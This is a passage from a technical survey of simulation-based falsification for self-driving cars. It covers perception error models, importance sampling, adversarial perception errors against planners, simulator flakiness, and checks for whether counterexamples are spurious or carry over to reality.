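To fit such a model, an engineer runs the real detector on labelled recordings and compares its detections with the labelled objects to find which objects it missed and how far off its other detections were. A small neural network then learns to predict these errors from properties that a simulator also stores, such as an object's distance and how much of it is hidden. During a simulation, the model might give a half-hidden van at 40 metres a 5% chance of a miss. The simulator would remove the van from the planner's list of objects in about 1 frame in 20.

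Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, argue that a simulation doesn't need realistic images if its simulated perception is accurate in the same situations as real perception. They fitted a model to YOLO-v3, an image-based object detector, using 37,498 labelled obstacles from KITTI, each described by 14 numbers covering its type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion. Given one detected and one missed obstacle, the model rated the detected one as more detectable 78% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The 14 numbers therefore leave much of the detector's behaviour unexplained. They don't include weather or time of day, and the model covers only misses, not phantom objects.

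### Estimating the chance of a rare crash

A good detector rarely misses an obstacle for long enough to cause a crash. If it misses 1% of frames independently and a crash takes 20 misses in a row, the chance is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Random sampling will never find such a run. Innes and Ramamoorthy used importance sampling, which makes misses more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards by giving each crash a weight:

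weight = probability of the run under the fitted model / probability of the run under the search

If the search raises the miss rate from 1% to 50%, each miss multiplies the weight by 0.02, and ten misses in a row multiply it by about 10⁻¹⁷. The estimated crash probability is the average weight over all runs, counting safe runs as zero.

In the experiment, one car followed 15 metres behind another at 70 kilometres per hour until the car in front stopped abruptly. The specification, written in signal temporal logic, required a gap of at least 2 metres at all times. The search ran ten batches of 100 simulations. After each batch, it used the least safe runs to adjust the chance of a miss at each distance.

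| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model, unchanged | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Car misses the obstacle in half of all frames | 77 of 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Learned miss rate for each distance | 52 of 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Missing the detection in half of all frames produced the most crashes but a far worse estimate than the learned search. It added misses at distances where they made no difference, so its crashes came from sequences that are almost impossible under the fitted model. The learned search kept the detection rate at 98% to 99.9% at safe distances and lowered it only where a failure to brake would cause a crash.

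The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is still not a believable crash rate. It assumes that, given the 14 numbers, a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. Suppose one car in 10,000 has an unusual shape that the detector misses in every frame. The chance of crashing into a randomly chosen car that stops abruptly is then at least 1 in 10,000. But these cars add only about 0.01 percentage points to the miss rate per frame, so a model fitted to single frames would barely change. The search gives better evidence about which misses lead to a crash than about how often crashes happen, since which misses lead to a crash depends on the planner and the brakes.

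### Errors that score well and still cause a crash

Developers usually judge a detector by a score averaged over many objects. One common choice is the nuScenes detection score, named after a public driving dataset. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) gives its formula, which amounts to

score = ½ × average precision + ½ × average of (1 − min(1, error))

Average precision is high when the detector finds most objects and reports few that aren't there. The second average covers errors in the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of the objects the detector finds. A perfect detector scores 1.

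Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for errors that keep such scores high and still make the planner break a driving rule, such as avoiding collisions. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Delete one vehicle from the planner's list for the whole run, and repeat this for each vehicle. Keep the vehicles whose absence causes a crash.
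2. Shorten each deletion, by repeatedly halving the interval, to find the shortest gap that still causes a crash.
3. Replace some of the remaining misses with detections that are slightly wrong in position or direction. Keep a change if the score rises and the car still crashes.

They tested two planners in five simulated scenarios. Before the search, they tuned the system until 100 random samples from an error model of BEVFusion, a camera and lidar detector, caused no collision in any scenario. The search nevertheless found failures in all five. These results come from a version of the score that also penalises long gaps in detection:

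| Scenario | Missed detections | Successful detections | Mean position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 1 | 383 | 0.12 m |
| Overtaking | 2 | 339 | 0.21 m |
| Right turn | 6 | 807 | 0.14 m |
| Following a car that overtakes | 35 | 674 | 0.05 m |
| Following a car in lane | 63 | 410 | 0.55 m |

Most of the errors the algorithm found scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's results on held-out recordings. The algorithm concentrated them when the car was close to the vehicle it hit. Sometimes it shifted the position a little further each time, which misled the tracking software. The earlier random tests were also weaker evidence than they might seem, since 100 runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 3%.

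### Which errors matter to the planner

A detection score averages over objects and frames, so it can stay high when the only serious error occurs at the worst moment. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, measure a perception error by its effect on the planner's choice between actions. They treat the planner as choosing the action with the highest expected utility. If a* is the best action given the true scene and a is an alternative, the planner's preference is

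ξ = expected utility of a* − expected utility of a

Their measure, TIP, compares ξ under the perceived scene with ξ under the true scene, and takes the largest drop over all alternatives.

In one of the paper's examples, a car 2 metres wide drives along the middle of a road with a traffic cone 2 to 3 metres to its left. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the car hits the cone and 0 otherwise, and braking hard has a utility of −5. The last row of the table adds a larger error for comparison.

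| Perceived position of the cone | Driving on | Braking hard | Preference for driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 m to the left (correct) | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| 0–1 m to the left | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| 2–3 m to the right | 0 | −5 | +5 |

An error of 2 metres makes the car brake hard for no reason and has a TIP of −10, while an error of 5 metres changes nothing and has a TIP of 0.

As in the emergency-braking study, missing the nearest object is not always the most serious error. Li and Yang simulated a car that needed about 30 metres to stop and failed to detect a stationary obstacle. TIP rated the miss as worst at 30 metres, because at 20 or 25 metres the car would have crashed even if it had detected the obstacle. They also collected 258 pairs of scenarios for which TIP and another measure ranked the errors differently. Ten human drivers ranked the errors as TIP did 82% of the time when the other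 measure was the nuScenes score.

TIP values apply only to the planner used to compute them. Cong and Luong found 79 frames in which a higher camera resolution changed the results of both a braking controller and a learned planner. In 40 of those frames, the higher resolution helped one system and harmed the other.

Detection scores are better at comparing whole detectors. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors into the same simulated car and found that the nuScenes score correlated with the number of collisions with a magnitude of 0.91. For the average change in the planned path, a planner-based measure, the magnitude was only 0.77. They used one planner and did not test TIP. Their result is compatible with Sadeghi and colleagues' attacks. A detector with a better average score will usually make fewer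 harmful errors, but a falsifier searches for individual errors.

A falsifier can also work out in advance where a missed object would matter. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert hypothetical objects into a scene, one at a time, and map where each one changes the planner's action. They use the map to decide which parts of an image need high resolution, but a falsifier could use it to choose which objects to delete. The map covers a single moment, so the falsifier would still have to run simulations to find how long a miss must last to cause a failure.

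### EMPERROR

Simple error models treat each object separately, so they can't reproduce errors that depend on the rest of the scene. Camera-based detectors, for example, often report one vehicle twice, at different distances along the same line of sight. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that considers all the objects and the road map together and can also generate phantom objects. For each possible detection, it predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of 32 latent variables. A second network turns values of these variables into detections, so different values produce different errors in the same scene.

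Hanselmann and colleagues fitted the model to three camera detectors and used it to test a planner trained on human driving. The search started from the average hidden numbers and changed them in small steps to bring the planned path closer to another object. It could move each number by at most one, two or three standard deviations. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision within 3 seconds:

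| Detector | Real detector | Model, no search | 1 standard deviation | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

At the loosest limit, collisions rose by 65% to 85%, which is two or three more per 100 scenes. These collisions were in single 3-second plans for recorded scenes, not in simulated drives. A real car would replan many times in those 3 seconds and might recover if the error was brief.

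### Searches with assumed noise

Much of the later work has improved the search but assumed the errors instead of fitting them to a detector. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model to produce noise sequences that cause collisions at an intersection. For comparison, they ran 707 million random simulations of one scenario and got 1,028 collisions. They chose the noise level to get a reasonable failure rate, so this rate does not describe any real sensor.

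Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks as another vehicle cut in ahead. They added noise to that vehicle's perceived position. At 50 metres, the noise along the road had a standard deviation of 2 metres. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. A reinforcement-learning search caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A diffusion-based search caused nine collisions in 300 runs, but the noise it found was far more probable.

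In four of those nine collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could, but that does not make them spurious. The 2,000 runs without a collision suggest that the cut-in itself was survivable, so the false positions probably led the truck into a situation where it could no longer avoid a collision.

### Would the real detector make this error?

If the real detector would never produce the error sequence, the crash can't be attributed to the car, and the counterexample is spurious. Kundu and colleagues could expose bad imitations by rerunning each violation on the actual system. Here a rerun needs camera images, which the search left out, so engineers often use weaker checks instead.

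The fitted model gives each sequence of errors a likelihood. The error sequences that Sadeghi and colleagues found ranked between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the likelihoods for BEVFusion's real output, which makes them look ordinary. But the probability of a failure also depends on how many similar sequences cause one. When they changed the errors slightly at random, many of the crashes disappeared, so those failures occupied only small regions of the space of possible error sequences.

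A search can also return a sequence that combines one almost impossible error with many unusually accurate detections. Suppose that position errors are normal and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, in a run of 100 frames. An ordinary sequence has a squared error of about one variance per frame, so its log-likelihood is about 50 below the maximum. A sequence with one error of 5 metres and 99 perfect frames has about the same log-likelihood, but an error of 5 metres or more would occur in only about 1 run in 10²¹. Sadeghi and colleagues' sequences are similar in that the planner perceives vehicles not involved in the crash almost perfectly. Engineers should therefore check the errors that caused the crash separately from the rest of the run.

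Another check limits the size of each error. In EMPERROR, the errors that caused collisions were no larger, as a group, than the real detector's. But errors that are each ordinary can form a combination that never occurs. If 32 latent variables are independent, the chance that all of them lie at least three standard deviations from their means in a chosen direction is about 10⁻⁹². Hanselmann and colleagues penalise improbable values, which discourages such combinations but does not exclude them.

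Warner and colleagues treat the noise as a requirement, so they don't need to know what a particular sensor does. They argue that any sensor that meets the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That follows only if the requirement also covers how long errors last. Tracking software can average out errors that change at random from frame to frame, but not an error that makes a vehicle appear 1 metre too far away in every frame.

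The most direct way to check a counterexample is to render the scene and run the real detector on it. None of the three studies with fitted error models did this for the failures they found. In the running example, a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, and the car violates the specification if it waits 1.5 seconds or more before braking. An engineer can render those 1.5 seconds with different coats, backgrounds and light levels, and run the complete car on each version. The detector doesn't have to reproduce the exact error sequence, as long as the car still violates the specification. If thousands of versions produce no violation, the counterexample is probably spurious, although an untested image could still cause one.

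### When to leave out the images

Searching over errors is better for finding out which perception errors the planner can tolerate. It works while the detector is still changing, and its results can become requirements for the perception team, such as "never lose a pedestrian within 30 metres for 1.5 seconds". It also suits failures that need a long chain of errors, and simulators that produce unrealistic images. Innes and Ramamoorthy estimate that rendering and processing images increases the computation needed by about a factor of ten.

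Testers need images to find out what the detector will miss. An error model could not have revealed that an orange vehicle standing behind traffic cones hid them from the detector, or that an aircraft's own shadow caused errors in TaxiNet, unless someone had already included colour or shadows among the model's inputs. Images are also necessary for testing driving software that computes steering directly from camera input, because it has no object list to alter, and for checking specifications that only an image network can evaluate.

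An engineer who can search over both errors and images can search over errors first, then look for images that cause the harmful ones. A fitted model should not be the only source of errors, because the search cannot find failures caused by errors the model cannot generate. For instance, Innes and Ramamoorthy's model would never make the car brake for an object that isn't there. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) provides six hand-designed types of false perception that can fill such gaps. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) runs each scenario with and without the added errors, which shows whether the car would have failed anyway.

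## Confirming that a returned violation happened in the simulated world

Before looking for a fault in the car, an engineer who receives a counterexample has to find out whether the car really came too close to the pedestrian in the simulation, and whether a better car could have avoided doing so. The checks below start with those that need only computer time and end with those that need people. The engineer can stop as soon as one check settles the question.

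The first step is to save the flagged run, including the true positions at every time step, the camera images and the messages between the car's software modules. The same scenario may turn out differently when it is rerun, so the saved run may be the only record of the violation.

### Rerunning the scenario

Rerunning a scenario can expose a one-off simulator glitch. Many simulators give different results from run to run, even with fixed random seeds.

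In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on a game engine. They called a scenario flaky if the number of violations of any requirement changed between runs. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) defined flaky scenarios more narrowly, as those that pass a requirement in some of ten runs and fail it in others. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 658 collisions that eight search tools had found in the driving software Apollo and reran each scenario nine times.

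| Study | Simulator and driver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 43.6% of scenarios flaky |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | MetaDrive, built-in driver | 0.3% flaky |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Pylot | 0–6% flaky, depending on the requirement |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Transfuser | 0–40% flaky |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in driver | 22–74% flaky |
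| Huai and colleagues | Apollo's own simulator | 28.4% of collisions did not recur in every rerun |

In all 220 CARLA scenarios, two runs of the same scenario diverged, and in 217 of them the difference appeared within the first three sensor readings. Small differences can grow. In some runs of one scenario, another vehicle overtook the car and cut in, causing a severe crash, while in other runs it stayed behind and the collision was mild enough for the car to continue. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that the causes are parallel computations that finish in varying order, rounding errors, and code that depends on the computer's clock instead of simulated time.

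The system under test can also introduce randomness. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift controller that uses a randomised search to assign lifts, so its behaviour varies even in a deterministic simulator. Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input, but Huai and colleagues found that the timing of the messages it receives varies from run to run.

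A violation that does not recur may still be real. In one of Huai and colleagues' scenarios, Apollo avoided a collision in 16 of 20 runs. If a car crashes in 20% of runs, there is a 51% chance that three reruns will show no crash, and an 11% chance that ten will show none. A car that crashes that often at the same junction is clearly defective. Amini and colleagues watched reruns of 40 flaky scenarios and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11 others, vehicles behaved erratically, for example by spinning around. The remaining 28 showed plausible driving that differed slightly from run to run. They would exclude only the physically impossible scenario.

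*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky and excluded from its dataset. This makes sense for training data, but an engineer who discards flaky counterexamples will discard real crashes. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes trusting results more when two simulators agree on them.

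A violation that recurs on every rerun may still be false, because reruns show how often the checker flags a scenario, not whether the flag is correct.

Huai and colleagues reproduce planning failures without waiting for the crash to happen again. Their tool uses the recorded messages to work out which inputs the planner received at each moment, then feeds them to it again. For all 658 collisions, the planner produced the same faulty path as before. The replay confirms the planner's output, but it does not run the rest of the car.

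Osikowicz and colleagues recommend measuring a simulator's flakiness before a study by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each. At 5 minutes per run, this takes at least 25 hours.

### Recomputing the specification from simulator state

If the simulator stores positions, a short program can compute the robustness of the saved run from the true distances, without a network. If the result is positive, the learned checker was wrong and the counterexample is spurious. The program must use the saved run, because the car might brake in time on a rerun, which would make a real violation look like a checker error.

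The program can still measure the wrong distance. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long stops with its bumper 4 metres from the pedestrian. Its centre is then 6.25 metres away, so a program that measures from the centre will dismiss a real violation.

A simulator's built-in checks can also be unreliable. According to Osikowicz and colleagues, CARLA 0.9.15 has a known fault in its collision detection, which may explain why collision results varied so much between runs. A program that computes collisions from the objects' positions and sizes avoids this fault, and it can also check for impossible movements, such as a pedestrian covering 8 metres in a tenth of a second.

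When only part of the specification depends on a network, the lenient and strict verdicts described earlier show whether someone still has to check the network's output.

### Asking a second predicate

If there is no simulator state, or the condition can't be written in terms of positions, the engineer can run a second, independently trained network on the saved images.

In the earlier example of rare hazards, a checker flagged 1,094 of 100,000 random runs, and only 95 of the flags were real. Suppose a second network has the same error rates, detecting 95% of hazards and raising a false alarm on 1% of safe runs. It confirms about 90 of the 95 real flags. How many of the 999 false alarms it also confirms depends on how often the two networks make the same mistakes:

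| Share of the first network's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms remaining | Share of confirmed flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 47% |
| 30% | 300 | 23% |
| 50% | 500 | 15% |

The second network's overall false-alarm rate is 1% in every row, so an ordinary accuracy test would not show which row applies. In the *FailBench* study of robot videos, the errors of an average pair of models overlapped by 28%. If both models made equally many errors, each repeated about 44% of the other's. Some of that overlap is due to chance, because the models were often wrong.

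In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) found a case where two programs agreed completely and were both wrong. The programs, both trained on the same photographs, check whether a computer-generated image resembles a classifier's training data. They accepted every image based on the ImageNet collection. Two human judges gave matching verdicts on ten images from one generator, and they rejected four of those because they showed no real object.

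An engineer who also has a conventional simulator can recompute the specification from simulator state to find some of the first network's false alarms, then measure the overlap by counting how many of them the second network repeats. If the networks disagree on a flagged run, a person should look at it, because automatically rejecting such runs would discard about 5 of the 95 real hazards.

### Changing the images slightly

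If the checker's verdict flips after a change to the saved images that is too small to see, the checker is probably at fault. The engineer can test this by shifting the images by a pixel, brightening them by 1% or adding faint noise, then running the checker again. The car's path in the saved run stays the same, so the correct verdict can't change.

Changing the scene and rerunning the whole simulation is a different test. A slightly lighter coat might let the car's own network detect the pedestrian, which would remove the crash even though the original was real. In the emergency-braking study by Dreossi and colleagues, moving the obstacle sideways also turned real crashes into safe runs.

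The size of the change in the reading also matters. If the estimated distance jumps from 4.5 to 12 metres when the image shifts by one pixel, the first estimate is not credible. If it moves from 4.9 to 5.1 metres, the verdict also flips, but only because the car was near the limit, and the violation may still be real.

Small changes will not expose every error. A network that mistakes a poster for a person, for example, will probably do so at any brightness. It can also be hard to tell whether a change is small enough to preserve the correct label. Riccio and Tonella tested DLFuzz, a tool that adds faint noise to an image until a classifier misreads it. People still read 99% of the altered images as fives when the originals were handwritten fives, but the figure was only 50% when the originals were small, blurred photographs of house numbers.

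### Testing whether the input is valid

A network's error is little evidence of a fault if people can't tell what the image shows. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the expected labels, even if it doesn't look realistic. They recruited 220 people online to label images from five generators designed to make classifiers fail.

People could read 81% of the generated house numbers on average across the generators, but only 38% of the readable ones still showed the original digit. In the rest, the generator had changed the correct answer, so a classifier that no longer reported the original digit was not necessarily wrong. For one generator, Sinvad, 90% of the images were readable and only 9% kept their digit.

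The same problem can arise when a generative model edits driving videos, because a model that adds snow may also erase the pedestrian. In a conventional simulator the pedestrian remains in the scene, but fog or darkness can make them invisible to any camera. An engineer learns little about the network from such a run, but it may still reveal a planning fault, because a careful driver slows down in fog.

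Automatic validators can screen large numbers of images. Riccio and Tonella tested two that use autoencoders and reject images the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Their results matched human judgments 78% of the time. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) had earlier used such a validator to check tests from several generators, and classified an average of 42% of the tests as invalid. That figure probably overstates how many of them people couldn't read. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the same kind of validator accepted only 37% of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, while people accepted all of them. Such a validator would probably also reject many of the unusual scenes that a falsifier searches for.

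*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an original image with its altered version using 13 measures of similarity. A classifier uses those measures to decide whether the alteration is valid. When the classifier is unsure, a person labels a few of the remaining pairs and the classifier trains again. The tool averaged 97% accuracy, well above two earlier methods given the same amount of human labelling. One of its two test sets contained photographs of power-grid equipment with artificial snow, fog and rain. The tool needs an original image for comparison, so it suits edited recordings better than scenes that a simulator renders from scratch.

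### Failures that no system could avoid

Some counterexamples are spurious because no car could have prevented the violation. In the running example, where a car needs v²/10 metres to stop from v metres per second, suppose the falsifier sets the speed and a pedestrian steps into the lane d metres ahead. Braking cannot keep the car more than 5 metres away when

v²/10 + 5 ≥ d

At 10 metres per second, this excludes every pedestrian who steps out within 15 metres.

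Engineers often don't know such limits in advance. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, learn them from test results. A failure model is a set of rules that predict which inputs will fail. Their method has five steps:

1. Run random tests, add more tests of whichever result is rarer, and record the robustness of each.
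2. Train several models to predict robustness from the inputs, and select the one with the smallest error.
3. Generate new tests and predict their robustness. If adding or subtracting the model's error would not change the sign, accept the prediction. Otherwise run the test and retrain the models.
4. Learn short rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the test fails".
5. Keep the rules for which every matching test failed, and give them to an expert.

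With a model error of 2, for example, the method accepts a predicted robustness of 8 as a pass. If the prediction is −1, it runs the test, because the true value could be anywhere from −3 to 1. The learned failure models averaged 83% accuracy. Of the tests they predicted would fail, 72% actually failed, which is a good reason to give the expert only the rules without exceptions.

One of the two main test systems was a program that divides a network's capacity among eight classes of traffic, numbered 0 to 7, to keep video calls smooth. One rule was

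if class 5 + class 6 + class 7 > 75% of their combined maximum, then fail

An expert with more than 25 years of experience approved all seven rules for this system. Six matched the expert's expectations, but the expert could not have estimated the limit in this rule. Inspecting the source code then showed that these three classes have priority over the others, which explained why their combined traffic needs a limit.

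The other system was an aircraft autopilot. One of its requirements was to reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. The method found this rule, in which both conditions apply to the first 300 seconds:

if pitch wheel ≤ −28 and throttle ≤ 0.1, then fail

The pitch wheel sets how far the nose points up or down, so in these tests the pilot was pointing the aircraft down with almost no power. Jodat and colleagues checked the rules against the aircraft's handbook, which says that climbing requires enough throttle and a nose that does not point down. They confirmed that 47 of the 56 autopilot rules described spurious failures. The other nine might describe real faults.

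Those nine rules show the danger of using learned rules as an automatic filter. Suppose the car's network never detects a pedestrian when the brightness is below 0.2, and the car hits the pedestrian every time. The method would learn "if brightness < 0.2, then fail", with no exceptions. An engineer who assumed that such rules describe impossible tests would remove the car's worst fault from the results, because a fault looks more like a physical limit the more consistently it causes failures.

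To tell them apart, the engineer can ask whether a better system would also have failed. In the dark scenes, a car that braked fully from the first moment would have stopped in time, so the rule describes a fault. The network rule is harder to judge because the source code shows why the program fails above 75% but does not prove that a better program would fail there too.

### Asking people

As a last check, a person can watch the run and decide whether the car did anything wrong. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such judgements match an automatic test. The paper's tool edits recorded driving video according to a traffic rule, for example by adding a red light, and flags a violation if the driving software's predicted speed or steering does not change as the rule requires. Fifteen licensed drivers watched 118 pairs of original and edited videos and judged whether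 the software's response was reasonable.

| Share of all cases | Drivers saw a violation | Drivers saw no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged a violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Tool flagged nothing | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The tool flagged 44.1% of the cases, and the drivers confirmed about two thirds of those (29.3 / 44.1). The drivers saw violations in 48.3% of the cases, and the tool missed about 39% of those (19.0 / 48.3).

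The confirmed share would be much lower if violations were rare. The tool flagged about 61% of the cases in which drivers saw a violation and 29% of the others. At those rates, if only 1 case in 100 contained a violation, about 2% of the tool's flags would be correct.

The drivers' judgements are not ground truth either. The drivers often disagreed with each other (kappa of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of their disagreements with the tool were about what counts as good driving. In one case, the software slowed down for an added red light, which satisfied the tool, but the drivers expected it to stop. In another, the software kept its speed in added snow, which the tool flagged but the drivers thought was safe.

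People can disagree even about simple questions. In Riccio and Tonella's study, pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 76% of the generated house numbers, depending on the generator. A narrow question such as "was the car less than one car length from the pedestrian?" at least removes disagreements about driving style. The engineer should ask several people separately and include some runs that the checker passed, so the judges do not assume every run contains a violation.

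### The running example

Suppose the falsifier returns four runs of the emergency-braking scenario, and the engineer reruns each one ten times and recomputes the margin from the saved positions:

| What happened in the flagged run | Reruns flagged again | Lowest true distance minus 5 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops 10 m away, but the checker estimates 4.5 m at one moment | 10 of 10 | +5 m | Checker error |
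| The car's network misses a dark coat at first, and the car stops 4 m away | 6 of 10 | −1 m | Real violation |
| A pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of the car at 10 m/s, and the car stops 2 m away | 10 of 10 | −3 m | No car could have avoided it |
| The pedestrian jumps 8 m in one time step and lands 1 m from the car | 0 of 10 | −4 m | Simulator fault |

An engineer who kept only the runs that recurred every time would keep two spurious counterexamples and discard the real one. Recomputing the margin reveals the checker error. The stopping-distance formula is enough to classify the third run, provided that the falsifier set the car's speed, and the pedestrian's impossible movement is enough to classify the fourth.

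If the first run were a video without stored positions, the engineer would need the other checks. For the frame at 2 seconds, which caused the false reading, a second network trained on different data estimates 12.1 metres. When the engineer shifts the frame by one pixel, the first network's estimate also rises to about 12 metres. The pedestrian is clearly visible, so the image is valid, and three people separately say that the car is more than one car length away. The flag is almost certainly a checker error, although only the missing positions could prove it.

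## Checking whether a simulated violation would occur outside the simulator

A car that came within 5 metres of a pedestrian in the simulation might have stopped in time on a real road. If the simulator's images or physics caused the violation, the counterexample is spurious, even though the checker judged the simulated scene correctly.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. It separates "false alarms", which are simulated failures that do not recur in reality, from "false confidence", which arises when driving in the simulator is too easy to expose real failures. Only 34 of the studies measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass or fail rates or how often a person had to take over. Most of the others compared things like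 the images or the car's path, so there is little direct evidence of how often simulated failures recur in reality.

### Images and physics

A small error in the simulator's physics can create a violation. Suppose the car in the running example starts to brake after 1.3 seconds. With real brakes, it slows by 5 metres per second every second and stops 7 metres from the pedestrian. If the simulator gives the tyres too little grip and the car slows by only 4 metres per second every second, it stops 4.5 metres away, and the falsifier returns the run.

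Rendered images can also cause a violation if unfamiliar shadows or textures make the car's network miss a pedestrian it would detect on a real road.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated the two causes with a small robot car and a simulated copy of it. They ran some tests entirely in simulation and others entirely in reality. In between, they had the real car drive on simulated sensor data, or on real sensor data with virtual objects added, which they call mixed reality. One driver was an end-to-end network that steered from camera images and had learned from 50 real laps. The other was modular, with lidar to detect obstacles and a separate planner. The table gives the number of failed runs:

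| Driver and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, same track | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the first row, every simulated failure was an artefact. The simulated physics was poor: the simulated car's left turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. But the driver failed just as often when it was given simulated images while controlling a real car in the real room, so the images alone were enough to cause the failures.

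The other two rows show false confidence. The modular driver's real failures came from its lidar perception, since they disappeared when the researchers gave the planner the true obstacle positions. The simulated lidar data were too clean to reproduce these failures. For the end-to-end driver, the same simulator produced too many failures on one track and too few on the other, so making the pass mark stricter or looser would not have corrected both errors. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts throughout, but there were few runs, and the method needs a physical car and a position-tracking system.

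### Testing in several simulators

Running a counterexample in another simulator takes much less effort than testing it physically. *MultiSim*, the method in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, builds this check into the search. The paper calls a failure simulator-agnostic if the system also fails the same scenario in a different simulator with equivalent capabilities. In the experiments, a failure had to occur in all three simulators (BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey) to qualify. BeamNG models vehicles as soft bodies that can deform, while Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and model vehicles as rigid bodies.

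The systems under test were three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. A run failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the lane's centre. MultiSim describes each road by the angles and lengths of its segments, runs it in two simulators, and uses a genetic algorithm to select and recombine roads. The algorithm favours roads on which:

- the car strays far from the centre in each simulator;
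- the two simulators give similar distances;
- the layout differs from roads it has already tried.

The researchers then drove a sample of the failing roads five times in the third simulator and counted a failure as simulator-agnostic only if the car failed all five times.

| Search method | Average share of sampled failures that carried over |
|---|---|
| One simulator | 47% |
| Separate searches in two simulators, combined afterwards | 65% |
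| MultiSim | 70% |

The comparison with a single simulator is uneven because a failure from one simulator had to recur in both of the others, while a failure from a two-simulator method had already occurred in two and had to recur only in the third. Searching jointly instead of separately raised the share by only 5 percentage points, although MultiSim found up to 3.4 times as many simulator-agnostic failures.

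The choice of simulators made a much larger difference. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the sampled failures carried over for one network and 98% for another, but only about 26% for the third, which steers partly by planned waypoints. For that third network, 80% carried over with BeamNG and Udacity. A pair of simulators that works well for one network therefore may not work well for another.

Some disagreements between simulators had visible causes. On short stretches of road before a left turn, one network moved into the left lane in BeamNG but stayed in its own lane in Donkey. The car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the cars in the other simulators, which may explain why so many failures there did not recur elsewhere. An engineer can check for this kind of fault before the search by sending the same steering commands to each simulator and comparing the turning circles.

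The study included no physical car, so the 99% measures agreement with a third simulator, not with reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their review that the reported benefits of using multiple simulators do not establish that results shared by simulators will match physical results. Simulators can share flaws. If two of them draw dark clothing without folds or highlights, a network may miss the same pedestrian in both. In the robot-car tests, the modular driver would probably also have appeared safe in other simulators with equally clean lidar data. A bend too tight for any car to follow would produce a spurious failure in every simulator.

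Disagreement between simulators also does not prove that a failure is an artefact. The MultiSim researchers trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on, and the roads it predicted fell between those that clearly failed and those that clearly passed. Near that boundary, a slight difference in physics can change the result. Discarding every disputed counterexample would remove many scenarios in which a real car might be barely safe or barely unsafe.

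### Reconstructions of real drives

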